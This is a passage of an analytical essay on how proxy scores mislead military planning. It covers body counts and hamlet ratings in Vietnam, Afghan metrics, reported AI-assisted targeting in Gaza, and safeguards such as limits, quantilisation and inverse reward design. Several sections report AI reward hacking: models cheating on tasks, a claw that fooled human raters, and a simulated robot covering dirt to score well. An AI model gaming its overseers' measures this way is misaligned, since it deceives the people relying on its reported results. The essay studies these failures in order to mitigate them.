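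Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes another 20 by cheating, and fails 30. Its success rate is 70 per cent if the testers count cheating as success, 50 per cent if they count it as failure, and about 63 per cent if they discard those tasks. Anyone evaluating a planning tool would face the same choice, although METR was not testing military plans. If a tool wins a simulated campaign by sending forces through a mountain, the evaluators have to decide whether to count that as a win, a loss or a fault in the test.

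### Does it matter if people decide?

Planning tools only recommend plans, so a flawed score cannot launch a raid by itself. Human approval separates these tools from agents that act on their own, and it is a good safeguard against mistakes that are visible in the plan. An officer who sees tanks crossing a mountain, for example, will reject the plan.

But the software filters the plans before anyone sees them. Suppose a tool considers ten plans, with one to ten raids a month, ranks them by number of raids and shows the commander the top three. By the earlier formula, ten raids are worth −10, nine are worth −4.5 and eight are worth 0. Of these, a commander with perfect judgement would choose eight. The best plan, with four raids and a value of 8, is seventh on the list, so she never sees it. She could reject all three, but she would first have to suspect that the software had discarded something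 better.

Human staffs also drop options before they brief a commander, but usually only a handful, and the commander can ask the officers who discussed them why they were rejected. Software may discard 997 of 1,000 plans using a single rule, and each of the three that remain may look reasonable on its own.

Human approval can also become the proxy. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared video clips of a robotic claw and chose the ones that came closer to showing it grasp an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. An officer reading a plan also has a limited view of it, and may have no similar cue for how residents will react.

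*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes a similar problem with length. Good answers may often be longer because they contain more information, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a planning tool trained on officers' approval could start producing plans with more annexes, or plans that don't mention the shopkeepers, because officers approve such plans more often. Approval rates would rise in both cases, and the staff would have to go back to the market to find out whether the plans had improved.

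## Measures that guided real campaigns

Armies have rewarded soldiers for good scores and used scores to choose targets, so past campaigns offer some test of the theory. The important details in each case are what people counted, who gained from a good number and what changed as a result. None of these armies is known to have used software that searched for the highest-scoring plan.

### How body counts entered strategy

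In February 1966, President Johnson met his commanders and South Vietnam's leaders in Honolulu. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, gave General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, a list of goals for the year. According to Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, a dissertation by an Army officer and historian, the list included these:

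- raise the population living in secure areas by 10 per cent
- raise the use of critical roads and railways by 20 per cent
- raise the destruction of enemy bases by 30 per cent
- add 235,000 people to the pacified population
- by the end of the year, inflict losses as fast as the enemy could put men into the field.

Westmoreland gave priority to the last goal. He compared guerrillas to termites eating the foundations of a house, and the enemy's regular units to bullies waiting nearby with crowbars. He thought South Vietnamese forces could deal with the guerrillas only if Americans kept the regular units away. For the next two years, his main military goal was to reach the "crossover point", where the enemy lost more soldiers than it could replace. His staff could tell whether they had reached it only by counting bodies.

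Daddis thinks the count was a reasonable proxy when fighting North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands, but of little use for judging whether a village in the Mekong Delta was escaping insurgent influence. In Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, American units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on a division of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. The survivors withdrew towards Cambodia, came back when the Americans left, and still had their political hold on the province.

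The crossover point had another weakness as a target. One Army report found that the enemy had started 88 per cent of the fighting. An opponent that decides when to fight also has considerable control over its losses, and during Attleboro the Viet Cong stopped fighting after the first week of November.

### Who gained from a high count

Under the US command's rules, a confirmed kill meant a body that somebody had seen, either a male of fighting age or another person known to have carried arms. An unarmed male farmer of fighting age therefore counted as an enemy soldier. Soldiers rarely marked the bodies, so two units could count the same one. Observers in aircraft also counted the dead. After a battle at Lo Khe in March 1966, the 1st Infantry Division reported 199 enemy dead and estimated another 300 from the air.

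Soldiers had several reasons to want a high number. Some described a kill as feeling like a touchdown in front of a home crowd. Units also offered formal rewards. The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest for its platoons called "Best of the Pack", with these points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each "possible body count" | +10 |
| Each crew-served weapon captured | +100 |
| Each tactical radio captured | +200 |
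| Each American soldier killed | −500 |

This reward table, which had no entry for civilians, was much like the one for AGAMOTTO's simulated squad. A platoon needed 50 "possible" bodies to offset one American death, which should have encouraged caution. Weapons and radios were hard to invent because somebody had to bring them back, but a platoon only had to claim a "possible" body.

Analysts in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office noted that commanders faced no penalty for overstating enemy losses, while those who reported low figures could face sharp questions about why so many Americans had died for so little result.

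Rewards for high body counts may have encouraged killing as well as exaggeration. *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) cites an account that Westmoreland commended the 11th Infantry Brigade for a claim of 128 enemy killed at My Lai, where the victims turned out to be civilians. In 1970 the Army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that emphasis on body counts led soldiers to break the rules of engagement. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) quotes his report and adds that research found similar incentives in Colombia led to civilian casualties.

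There is strong evidence that body counts were padded, since contemporary analysts and many veterans described it. The extent of the padding is unknown because there is no reliable count of the actual dead. The evidence that the metric itself caused more killing is weaker, because Westmoreland's strategy called for heavy firepower anyway.

### A measure that informs and a measure that rewards

Blanken and Lepore use a model to explain why leaders might trust such a number. In the model, political leaders cannot observe success directly, so they choose a metric. The military sees the situation on the ground and decides how to act. If the military shares the leaders' aim, the metric only has to inform them. But the military may also change what it does in response to the metric.

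In the paper's example, the enemy is either weak or strong, and the military can attack directly or indirectly. The numbers below come from the paper.

| Enemy and type of attack | True value | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enemy, direct attack | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak enemy, indirect attack | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong enemy, direct attack | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Strong enemy, indirect attack | 5 | 1 | 1 |

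A measure can be very informative and still lead to bad decisions when a military maximises it. A military that maximises Metric 1 always picks the better attack, but its leaders see a 1 either way and cannot tell a result worth 20 from one worth 5. A military that maximises Metric 2 always picks the worse attack, but leaders who understand this can work out exactly what happened, since a 1 means a weak enemy and a 2 means a strong one.

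Blanken and Lepore think American soldiers in the Second World War mostly shared their leaders' aim, because the Army had drafted them and they could go home only when the war was won. In Vietnam, soldiers went home after a year however the war was going, and career officers needed good numbers for promotion. Software that ranks plans by a score always resembles the soldiers and officers in Vietnam, because only the score affects its ranking. A staff could make a useful monitoring measure harmful just by copying it into the software's objective function.

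The model also predicts that leaders who are unsure which kind of military they have will be too optimistic, because they allow for the possibility that the troops achieved a high number by pursuing the real aim. Official statistics showed the US reaching the crossover point in December 1966, and in November 1967 Westmoreland publicly suggested that the end was in sight. About two months later, the communists launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam. This fits the prediction, but the two wars differed in many other ways, and Westmoreland, who was visiting Washington, had political reasons to sound confident.

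### Many measures and no agreed idea of progress

The command's monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports included force ratios, air sorties, lost weapons, the security of roads and bases, control of population and territory, and the defences of hamlets. Daddis therefore rejects as too simple the usual account that the Army relied on one bad number. In his view, the staff measured everything "and, in a real sense, measured nothing", because they seldom linked the figures to an objective or looked for trends.

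One reason he gives is that few officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency, and even fewer understood Vietnamese society. The other is that the command never settled whether the main threat came from regular units or from the Viet Cong's organisation in the villages, so it could not tell field commanders which figures mattered most.

In its report for March 1966, for example, the command listed as signs of progress a 27 per cent rise in battalion-sized operations, a 17 per cent rise in Viet Cong killed and a 16 per cent rise in air strike sorties. Two of these three figures measure American effort. The command acknowledged in the same report that the enemy's strength was "largely undiminished". With so many figures available, anyone could find support for any view of the war. In early 1970 *Time* magazine, quoted by History News Network, complained that for each good sign there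 was a less hopeful one.

Daddis's evidence does not show that the body count was harmless. He describes an informal hierarchy of measures in 1966 with enemy dead at the top, and in a 1974 survey, 55 per cent of Army generals who had served in Vietnam called the kill ratio misleading. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since the command had dozens of measures and no agreed way to weigh them, and so gave priority to the one closest to its commander's strategy. A planning tool that displays 40 indicators could go wrong in the same way if nobody had decided how they relate to the end state.

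### From 169 answers to one score

The Hamlet Evaluation System was the American scheme for rating South Vietnam's villages. When it began in 1967, US district advisers graded each hamlet from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies the next year found that these grades did not always match conditions, so the government hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system.

From July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly. Dell and Querubin reconstruct how a mainframe computer turned the answers into a score.

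1. The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 topics, or "submodels". For each topic, it started by treating five classes of hamlet, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely.
2. It used Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after each answer. To do this, it needed a table showing how likely each answer would be in a hamlet of each class.
3. It gave class A five points, B four, C three, D two and E one, and calculated the expected number of points.
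4. It rounded the result to the nearest whole number.
5. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one was left.

Suppose one topic has a single question, and the answer is that nobody attacked the hamlet this month. The designers think this answer has a probability of 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.8 in a B, 0.6 in a C, 0.4 in a D and 0.3 in an E. (These figures are invented.) Since the classes started out equally likely, the expected score is

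(5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 10.6 ÷ 3.0 = 3.53

which rounds up to 4, a B. If the designers had put the first probability at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the expected score would be 3.48, which rounds down to 3, a C. Nothing in the hamlet has changed. The real probabilities were hardly more certain than this. For one of the topics, the designers asked field officers to estimate them, got widely varying replies, dropped the extreme ones and averaged the rest.

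Rounding could then magnify a tiny difference. When the computer combined two topics, it averaged their rounded scores and rounded down. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49 was rounded to 5 and 4 and got a 4 overall, while a hamlet with 4.7 and 4.50 was rounded to 5 and 5 and got a 5. In their summary for VoxEU, Dell and Querubin explain that the computer did not save or print the unrounded scores, so Air Force planners saw only whole numbers.

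### What happened just below the line

Commanders considered the score when they planned each week's bombing, along with other factors including friendly troop positions and enemy movements. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to real-time intelligence. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before allocating a sortie, but the military shortened this process as the air war grew. This probably made a ready-made score for each hamlet more attractive.

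Rounding created a natural experiment, because hamlets at 4.49 and 4.50 were practically the same but received different rounded scores. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables among uncatalogued documents at an Army base, and they found the advisers' answers on computer tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. They used both to recalculate the missing decimals, then compared hamlets just below and just above the rounding thresholds, using about 12,000 hamlets in all.

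Before scoring, hamlets that just missed the higher score were similar in security, government and past bombing to those that just reached it. In the following quarter, the share of months with a strike near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in the hamlets that had just missed it, compared with an average of 28 per cent. From then until the American withdrawal, the gap averaged 4.4 points. During a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated scores but nobody circulated them, falling below a threshold made no difference to later bombing, which is good evidence that the score itself influenced the planners.

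Dell and Querubin then used the gap to estimate the effects of the strikes. The table shows these estimates for an increase from no strikes to the average level, which was strikes in 26 per cent of months.

| Outcome | Change, in percentage points | Average across the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | +15 | 19% |
| Local guerrilla squad active in the village | +27 | 38% |
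| Viet Cong political organisation active | +25 | 25% |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 | 16% |
| Village government collects taxes | −25 | 70% |
| All village committee posts filled | −21 | 84% |
| Access to a primary school | −16 | 88% |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | −13 | 29% |

Bombing appears to have strengthened the insurgents and made it harder for the government to establish itself, the opposite of what was intended. The guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so fighters moving in from elsewhere cannot fully explain their growth. The effects on neighbouring villages were small and mostly in the same direction.

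The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 49 points for the effect on guerrilla squads, and from 2 to 47 for the drop in tax collection. The estimates for attacks and civic groups narrowly miss statistical significance at that level.

The advisers who answered the questions might also have biased their answers. One veteran wrote in a memoir that advisers inflated them to show progress, although scores generally fell over the period of the study. Military records and opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers point in the same direction as the advisers' answers, so biased reporting is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

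A feedback loop made the damage worse. Bombing reduced a hamlet's security, which lowered its score the next quarter and made more bombing likely. The score was accurate at this point, since the hamlet had become less safe. The mistake was treating a low score as a reason to bomb. If the tool in the market district recommended more raids wherever security fell, and raids made security fall, its recommendations would look better supported every quarter.

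The experiment measures the effect of bombing only in places that the Air Force hit because of a marginally lower score, so it does not show that bombing fails in general. The estimates leave out strikes that planners would have ordered anyway because they had detailed intelligence on an important target. Most of the hamlets were also near the thresholds between A and B or B and C, so the results provide little evidence about the most dangerous places.

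It also shows the effects of bombing decisions that people made using a computer's ratings of hamlets, not the effects of software maximising those ratings. A tool told to raise the average rating would have recommended less bombing if it had accurately forecast how bombing affected that rating. If its forecast had been inaccurate, or if it could have influenced how advisers answered the questions, it might have done something just as harmful.

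Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between the Army and Marine commands. The Army favoured firepower and counted bodies, large operations and ammunition. The Marines put small units in villages, ran development projects and tracked the inputs to pacification. Hamlets on the Marine side had fewer Viet Cong attacks and better schools and health care. In a wider area around the boundary, people on the Marine side were 16 points more likely to say that they liked Americans. The two services differed in strategy as well as in what they measured, so the comparison cannot show that better measures produced better results.

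### Insurgent math in Afghanistan

Four decades later, American commanders in Afghanistan tried to take such effects into account. In guidance to his troops in 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who led the NATO force, argued that killing two out of ten insurgents could leave 20 or more, rather than eight, because the dead men's relatives would want revenge. This argument became known as "insurgent math". McChrystal also tightened the rules on air strikes.

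Written out, his sum is

10 − 2 + 12 = 20

so each death has to produce six recruits. That figure illustrates the idea and was not an estimate from data. Still, a tool that counted only the insurgents killed would leave the third number out and score every such raid as a gain.

The best-known test came from Luke Condra and colleagues in 2010. As Dell and Querubin summarise it, civilian casualties that counterinsurgents caused in Afghanistan were associated with more insurgent violence over the next six weeks to six months. The researchers found no such association in Iraq. Their work supports only the part of McChrystal's argument about civilians, and he was also talking about dead insurgents. It measured later violence instead of recruits, so it does not show whether the figure of six is roughly right.

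The difference between the two countries is awkward for anyone who wants to put a fixed penalty for civilian deaths into a forecast. Other research adds to the difficulty. A study of Chechnya found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled, while a survey in Afghanistan found that people whom NATO or government forces had harmed turned towards the Taliban, but that people whom the Taliban had harmed did not turn away to the same degree. A planner could reasonably expect civilian deaths to increase violence in a place like rural Afghanistan, but should not copy the size of the effect from one war to another. (None of this bears on whether the deaths are acceptable in the first place.)

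### Afghan measures that disappeared from view

In March 2009 President Obama promised "clear metrics to measure progress" in Afghanistan. A Washington Times commentary (2009) warned that metrics tend to become their own justification once a government adopts them. Blanken and Lepore objected instead that the debate was almost entirely about getting better information, and that hardly anyone asked how the chosen measures would change soldiers' behaviour. They traced the problem to leaders who could not explain how military activity was supposed to affect Afghanistan.

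The most prominent later measure was control of districts. The US-led command classed each of Afghanistan's 407 districts as controlled or influenced by the government, controlled or influenced by the insurgents, or held by neither side. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US government watchdog, published the results in its quarterly reports. The government's share fell from about 72 per cent in late 2015 to about 54 per cent in October 2018.

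In late 2017 the American commander, General John Nicholson, had announced a related goal: government control of 80 per cent of the population within about two years. In April 2019 SIGAR recorded that the command had stopped producing the district assessments. The command said they were of limited value for its commander's decisions. A year later, after the United States had signed an agreement with the Taliban, SIGAR recorded that the command was also withholding its data on enemy attacks, because the figures had become part of government discussions about the peace negotiations.

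SIGAR's record establishes only that publication stopped and what reasons the command gave. The timing fits the suspicion that officials hid the numbers because they looked bad, but the first reason the command gave could also be true. Assessments of district control rested on judgement, and attack counts are ambiguous for the reasons that Kalyvas's work on violence and control suggests. Still, even a flawed series has some value if its producers keep their methods constant, because outsiders can at least see the direction of change.

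The district series ended more than two years before the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, so nobody can check whether the measure would have given warning. Daddis, writing about Afghanistan during the war, observed that Americans expect effort to bring progress and progress to bring victory, even in a war without front lines. Without a consistent public record, people outside the military had little evidence to test that expectation.

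### Target production in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel began a bombing campaign in Gaza in which AI-assisted systems reportedly helped to find targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had told an Israeli newspaper earlier that year that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that one of these systems produced 100 a day during fighting in 2021. The military said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 in 51 days in 2014.

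These figures do not isolate the software's contribution. Israel may also have had more aircraft available, a larger stock of targets from earlier years and looser rules about what to hit. Like the American target counts in Iran, the figures measure output. Israel's stated aims were to destroy Hamas's ability to fight and govern and to bring back the hostages, and the number of targets struck does not show how close it came to either.

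Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, gave the most detailed account of how the systems worked in two investigations for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. The first, in November 2023, covered the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. One intelligence source said people in his unit felt judged by how many targets they generated.

The second investigation, in April 2024, concerned Lavender. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000. The sources said that a check of a sample found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. They also said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, and that commanders who wanted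 more targets lowered the rating at which a person qualified.

Lowering the cutoff for classifying someone as a militant raises the number of targets without anybody finding another militant. It probably also raises the error rate, because the added people are those the software identifies with the least confidence. A commander who saw only the daily total could mistake the increase for better intelligence.

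The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that the military does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described its software as a tool for analysts, who must independently verify that each target complies with international law and the military's own rules.

Part of this disagreement is about words, since a database that ranks people could fit both descriptions. The rest is about facts that outsiders cannot check. Abraham's sources were anonymous, though several gave similar accounts. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued at the start of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, which is consistent with what some of his sources said about looser limits. But the *Times* report doesn't confirm the error rate, the 20-second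 reviews or the changes in the cutoff. Investigators would need the ratings, approval logs and strike records to settle those questions. They would also need to know which strikes would have happened without the software before they could say how many deaths it contributed to.

### Which failures the cases show

| Case | Who gained from a good number | What went wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
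| Body counts | Soldiers, units and career officers | People could raise the count without advancing the aim (causal), and the enemy decided when to fight (adversarial) | Strong on padding, weaker on extra killing |
| Hamlet scores | Possibly advisers who wanted to show progress | A low score led to bombing, which lowered it further | Strong for hamlets near a threshold |
| Insurgents killed in Afghanistan | Not documented here | The count left out recruits and revenge | Moderate, and different in Iraq |
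| Afghan district control | A command with a related public goal | Outsiders lost the means to follow it | Strong on the fact, weak on the motive |
| Targets in Gaza | Intelligence staff, by one account | A lower cutoff could raise output (causal) | Anonymous and disputed |

Only the body count is a full example of Goodhart's law. The hamlet score is in some ways more worrying for designers of planning tools, because it could have been perfectly accurate and still led to the same harm. To find the problem, the Air Force needed to check what happened to the hamlets after it acted on the score, because comparing the score with conditions on the ground would not have revealed it.

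The analogy with AI is weakest on motive. American soldiers padded body counts to gain promotion or praise, or to face fewer questions from headquarters. A program that ranks plans has no such motives, so it would have no incentive to report nonexistent bodies unless its score depended on records it could change. But the officers who supply its data still have career incentives, so a tool trained on their reports could learn from padded counts even if nobody tampered with the software.

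Planning software also differs from Westmoreland's staff in speed and scale. His staff worked with a few familiar kinds of operation and took months to learn how each had gone. Software searches far more plans in far less time, but it is also easier to test. Nobody could run quick tests on the 25th Infantry Division, but a staff using software can change the value of a captured radio from 200 points to 20 and see at once whether the tool recommends something else.

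Some in the military also objected to the body count during the war. General Victor Krulak of the Marines told McNamara that the number of Viet Cong killed could be a dubious index of success if the killing devastated friendly areas. An Army study in March 1966 argued that the war had to be won in the villages. Westmoreland overruled both, partly for the defensible reason that he couldn't ignore the enemy's regular units, but he had heard the case against his measure. A planning tool that used body counts would give its commander a ranked list of operations without that case, so her staff would have to raise any objection.

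## Limits, multiple measures and the authority to revise them

A brigade cannot wait for a perfect measure of success, so it needs ways to limit the damage an imperfect one can do. These can change how the software searches for plans, what the commander sees, or who may alter the measure.

### Limits on the search

A constraint removes a plan from consideration, whereas a penalty subtracts points that better scores on other measures can offset. For the two plans to close the insurgents' court, suppose the commander rules out any plan forecast to cause more than one civilian death. The penalty for each death is 20 points.

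| | Assault | Cordon and talks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the compound | 90% | 60% |
| Average civilian deaths | 3 | 0.5 |
| Score if the compound is worth 100 points | 30 | 50 |
| Score if the compound is worth 1,000 points | 840 | 590 |
| Within the limit of one death? | No | Yes |

With the compound worth 100 points, the penalty and the limit both lead to the cordon. If an impatient superior raises the value to 1,000, the penalty leads to the assault, but the limit still excludes it. The best reason to use a limit is that nobody can override it by accident while adjusting another number.

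Many rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when and how they may use force, can be converted into limits. For example, a staff could have the software discard every plan that fires on a hospital. The law on proportionality is harder to convert, because whether harm is excessive depends on the military advantage. A raid that would kill 0.9 civilians on average to seize a tax ledger is within the commander's limit but may well be unlawful. Software can apply a limit that she sets below what she thinks the law allows, but a person still has to make the legal judgement on each plan that passes. Officers may also come to treat a limit as the amount of harm they are allowed to cause, which is one worry about the order that reportedly let Israeli officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

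Staffs will probably need both a limit on civilian harm and a penalty for it, because with a limit alone, differences in harm below it do not affect how a tool ranks plans. Suppose a small raid has a 62 per cent chance of taking the compound and would kill 0.95 civilians on average. A tool with only the limit would rank the raid above the cordon because its chance of success is two percentage points higher, even though it would kill almost half a civilian more on average. With the penalty added and the compound worth 100 points, the cordon scores 50 and the raid 43.

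Constraints also depend on forecasts, and a search through many plans tends to turn up some whose harm has been underestimated. Suppose the software considers 20 versions of an assault, each of which would kill 1.5 civilians on average, more than the limit allows. If the forecast has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly putting each version below the limit, and the errors are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one version passes. Applying the limit to a pessimistic forecast instead of an average one would reduce this risk.

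Opponents can exploit limits too. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect adversaries to present more "morally fraught targets" to forces that target efficiently, and to contest the norms behind tightly controlled rules of engagement. The insurgents in the district could move their court into a block of flats, and every plan to assault it might then fail the limit. If no plan passes, the tool should return none. It should also report which limit excluded which plans, so that the commander knows why her list is empty.

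### A robot that hid the dirt

In a small experiment, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tried to stop a learning agent from cheating in ways its designer already knew about. Osei simulated a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares with four pieces of dirt and a bin. A sensor counted the squares that did not look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug scored as well as removing it. The true reward counted only dirt the robot put in the bin.

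Osei trained one agent on the sensor's score alone. A second agent received the same score but lost two points whenever it covered dirt or finished an episode still carrying some.

| | Sensor score only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces of dirt put in the bin | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Pieces of dirt covered | 2 | 0 |

The two agents looked equally good when judged by the sensor alone. The penalties seem to have helped, but the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote those demonstrations and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the first agent, so the demonstrations may have mattered as much as the penalties.

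The paper calls its method constrained learning, but Osei used a fixed penalty and left a hard limit for future work. The hard limit would come with a guarantee. In this grid, every piece of dirt that leaves the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's hands, so

rise in sensor score = dirt in the bin + number of cheats

If the software stops the robot after K cheats, the dirt in the bin must be at least the rise in the sensor score minus K. A robot that never moved would also satisfy this, because the guarantee limits cheating but doesn't require the robot to collect any dirt.

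Some of the reported results appear inconsistent. Osei describes the second agent as free of both kinds of cheating but records one cheat for it. Because that agent covered nothing, the cheat must have been ending the episode while holding dirt. The sensor score reportedly rose by 2 for the first agent and 3 for the second, although both finished on 23 and the paper describes a single fixed layout. Each result comes from one trained agent, so the experiment is best taken as an illustration.

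The larger difficulty for a brigade is that its staff cannot list every bad plan that would raise the score, whereas Osei knew both ways to cheat and could write a penalty for each. The staff can forbid the software to close the market, since that is an obvious way to stop traders from paying the tax there, but tax collectors will think of new tricks after the list is finished.

### Accepting a good-enough plan

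Another approach is to search less hard for the best solution. Zvijac (2012) argues in *An Alternative Approach for Operational Assessment* that military operations rarely have a best solution, because the enemy adapts and the aims change. Zvijac works at CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy. He recommends that commanders look for "good enough" situations and create the conditions for an acceptable end state instead of pursuing a fixed one. In the 2011 Libyan campaign, for instance, guidance was unclear about whether the aim was to protect civilians or to change the regime, and each aim would have needed its own measures of success.

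His main example is the campaign against pirates off Somalia. Counting attacks and arrests, he writes, does not help a commander decide where to send ships next. He would look for signs that the pirates have fewer options, such as a smaller operating area or a greater need for supply ships. Similarly, a brigade could ask whether the tax collectors can work on fewer roads.

Zvijac acknowledges that a commander who moves in short steps may wander off course, overcorrect or treat symptoms. He also recommends measures of performance where effects are too hard to measure, arguing that some activities have helped before. That advice is risky in the district, where it could mean going back to counting patrols.

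A "good enough" threshold does not by itself determine which plan the software chooses. The brigade in the earlier example has tried at most three raids a month. A straight line fitted to its results forecasts a value of 25.5 for ten raids, but the true value is −10. If the staff accepts any plan with a forecast of at least 7, both three raids and ten will pass. The rule is safe only if the software starts with familiar plans and stops at the first that passes.

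Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes that preference for familiar plans precise. The designer starts with a collection of plans that people might ordinarily write. The software scores them, keeps a top fraction q and picks one of these at random. No plan's chance of selection can then rise by more than a factor of 1/q. If hidden costs are never negative, it follows that

expected hidden cost ≤ (average hidden cost of an ordinary plan) ÷ q

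Suppose the staff's collection has 1,000 plans, and one of them has a flaw that the score misses and that would cost 500 points.

| How the software chooses | Greatest chance of picking the flawed plan | Greatest expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all the plans | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| At random from the top tenth | 1% | 5 |
| At random from the top hundredth | 10% | 50 |
| The highest score | 100% | 500 |

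The guarantee depends on the quality of the plans in the collection. If the brigade's officers have habitually written plans that alienate residents, the software will choose among those. A collection based on past practice would exclude plans for ten raids a month, but also plans for four, which was the best number. Repeated use also weakens the protection. If the flawed plan is always in the top tenth, a staff that makes 100 such choices has a 63 per cent chance of picking it at least once.

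A commander would also struggle to explain to a soldier's family that she had picked the plan at random. She could instead have the software draw five plans at random from the top tenth and choose among them herself. The chance that the five include the flawed plan is at most 5 per cent. But if she always takes the highest-scoring one, she gives up some of the protection for no benefit, because the software showed her five so that she could use her own judgement.

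### Treating the written reward as evidence

Quantilisation assumes that the score may be wrong but does not try to work out where. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, does try. Software that learns goals from commanders uses their choices as evidence. In inverse reward design, the evidence is the reward that the designer wrote, together with the situations the designer had in mind when writing it. By Bayes' rule,

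probability of a goal, given the written reward ∝ probability that a designer with that goal would write that reward × prior probability of the goal

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have thought about, but it assumes much less about other situations. In the researchers' example, a designer rewards a robot for crossing terrain made of grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. Taken literally, the reward does not penalise crossing lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design cannot infer whether the designer would want it to avoid lava, so it goes around if it plans cautiously.

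Suppose a staff tests its score on a simulated district without schools, then uses it in a district that has them. The software finds that putting a police post in a school scores 20 and building a new post scores 15, but the test gave it no information about what the staff thinks of occupying a school. If the software considers penalties of 0, 10 and 50 points equally likely, the average penalty is 20, so the school plan is worth 0 on average and the new post wins. If it instead considers a bonus of 50 as likely as a penalty of 50, with zero also possible, the average adjustment is zero and the school plan wins. In that case, uncertainty protects the school only if the software also gives extra weight to bad possibilities or asks the staff.

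Asking is the most useful part for a planning tool, because a human has to approve its plans anyway. A captain can answer a question like "Your score has never covered schools. Do you want to use one?" in seconds. In a real district, though, almost everything differs somewhat from the simulation, and staff would soon switch off the warnings if the tool asked about every difference. To ask about schools, the software also has to recognise them as a distinct kind of building. And if the staff wrote a bad score for situations they knew well, as the 25th Infantry Division did when it awarded points for bodies, the software will infer the wrong goal with some confidence.

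### Several measures without a total

A staff can also keep its measures separate. NATO's command in Afghanistan tried this in 2012. Jonathan Schroden, a CNA analyst who helped design the method, describes it in his chapter of the volume by Williams and colleagues. General John Allen, its commander since 2011, wanted an assessment that would make senior officers discuss what to do next.

Allen's plan had eight essential tasks. Each subordinate command rated the tasks it knew about on a scale of 1 to 5 for security, governance, social and economic conditions, and relations with other countries. Every level had a written description. In a sample scale for securing an area, level 3 for security means the area is partly secure, with a moderate risk of slipping back. The commands also explained each rating in their own words.

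The resulting slide showed each command's rating as a separate coloured dot. Analysts read all the explanations before giving each area an overall rating, and did not calculate an average. If one headquarters rated governance at 2 and another rated it at 4, everyone in the room could see the difference, and someone had to explain it. An average of 3 would have hidden the disagreement, which is often the most useful information on the slide.

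People can still combine measures that are meant to be separate. Schroden describes an earlier system for rating districts that listed several criteria at each level. A rater who thought a district met some criteria at level 2 and others at level 4 might report a 3, even though nothing in the district matched the description of level 3. His group tried to avoid this by using one criterion in each area, or two at most. But the group's sample scale for governance covers both whether officials are present and whether they undermine security. A place where every official is present but takes bribes could rate near the top on one criterion and near the bottom on the other, so the rater might still choose a level in between.

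The slide itself also invited a kind of addition. It plotted the four ratings on axes at right angles and joined them to make a shape, and Schroden writes that more shaded area is better. If a, b, c and d are the ratings in order round the chart, and level 1 is one unit from the centre, then

area = ½ × (a + c) × (b + d)

On a radar chart with four axes, two ratings of 5 and two of 1 give an area of 10 if the 5s are opposite each other and 18 if they are side by side. An officer who judged progress by the area would be relying on a number that depends on the order of the axes, a problem that a plain table avoids.

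Software could present plans in the same way, with a forecast for each measure and no overall score. It could drop any plan that does worse than another on every measure. But the number of plans left tends to grow with the number of measures, and a commander comparing 40 plans on 12 measures will look for a shortcut. A staff should therefore use only a few main measures.

### Narrative assessment

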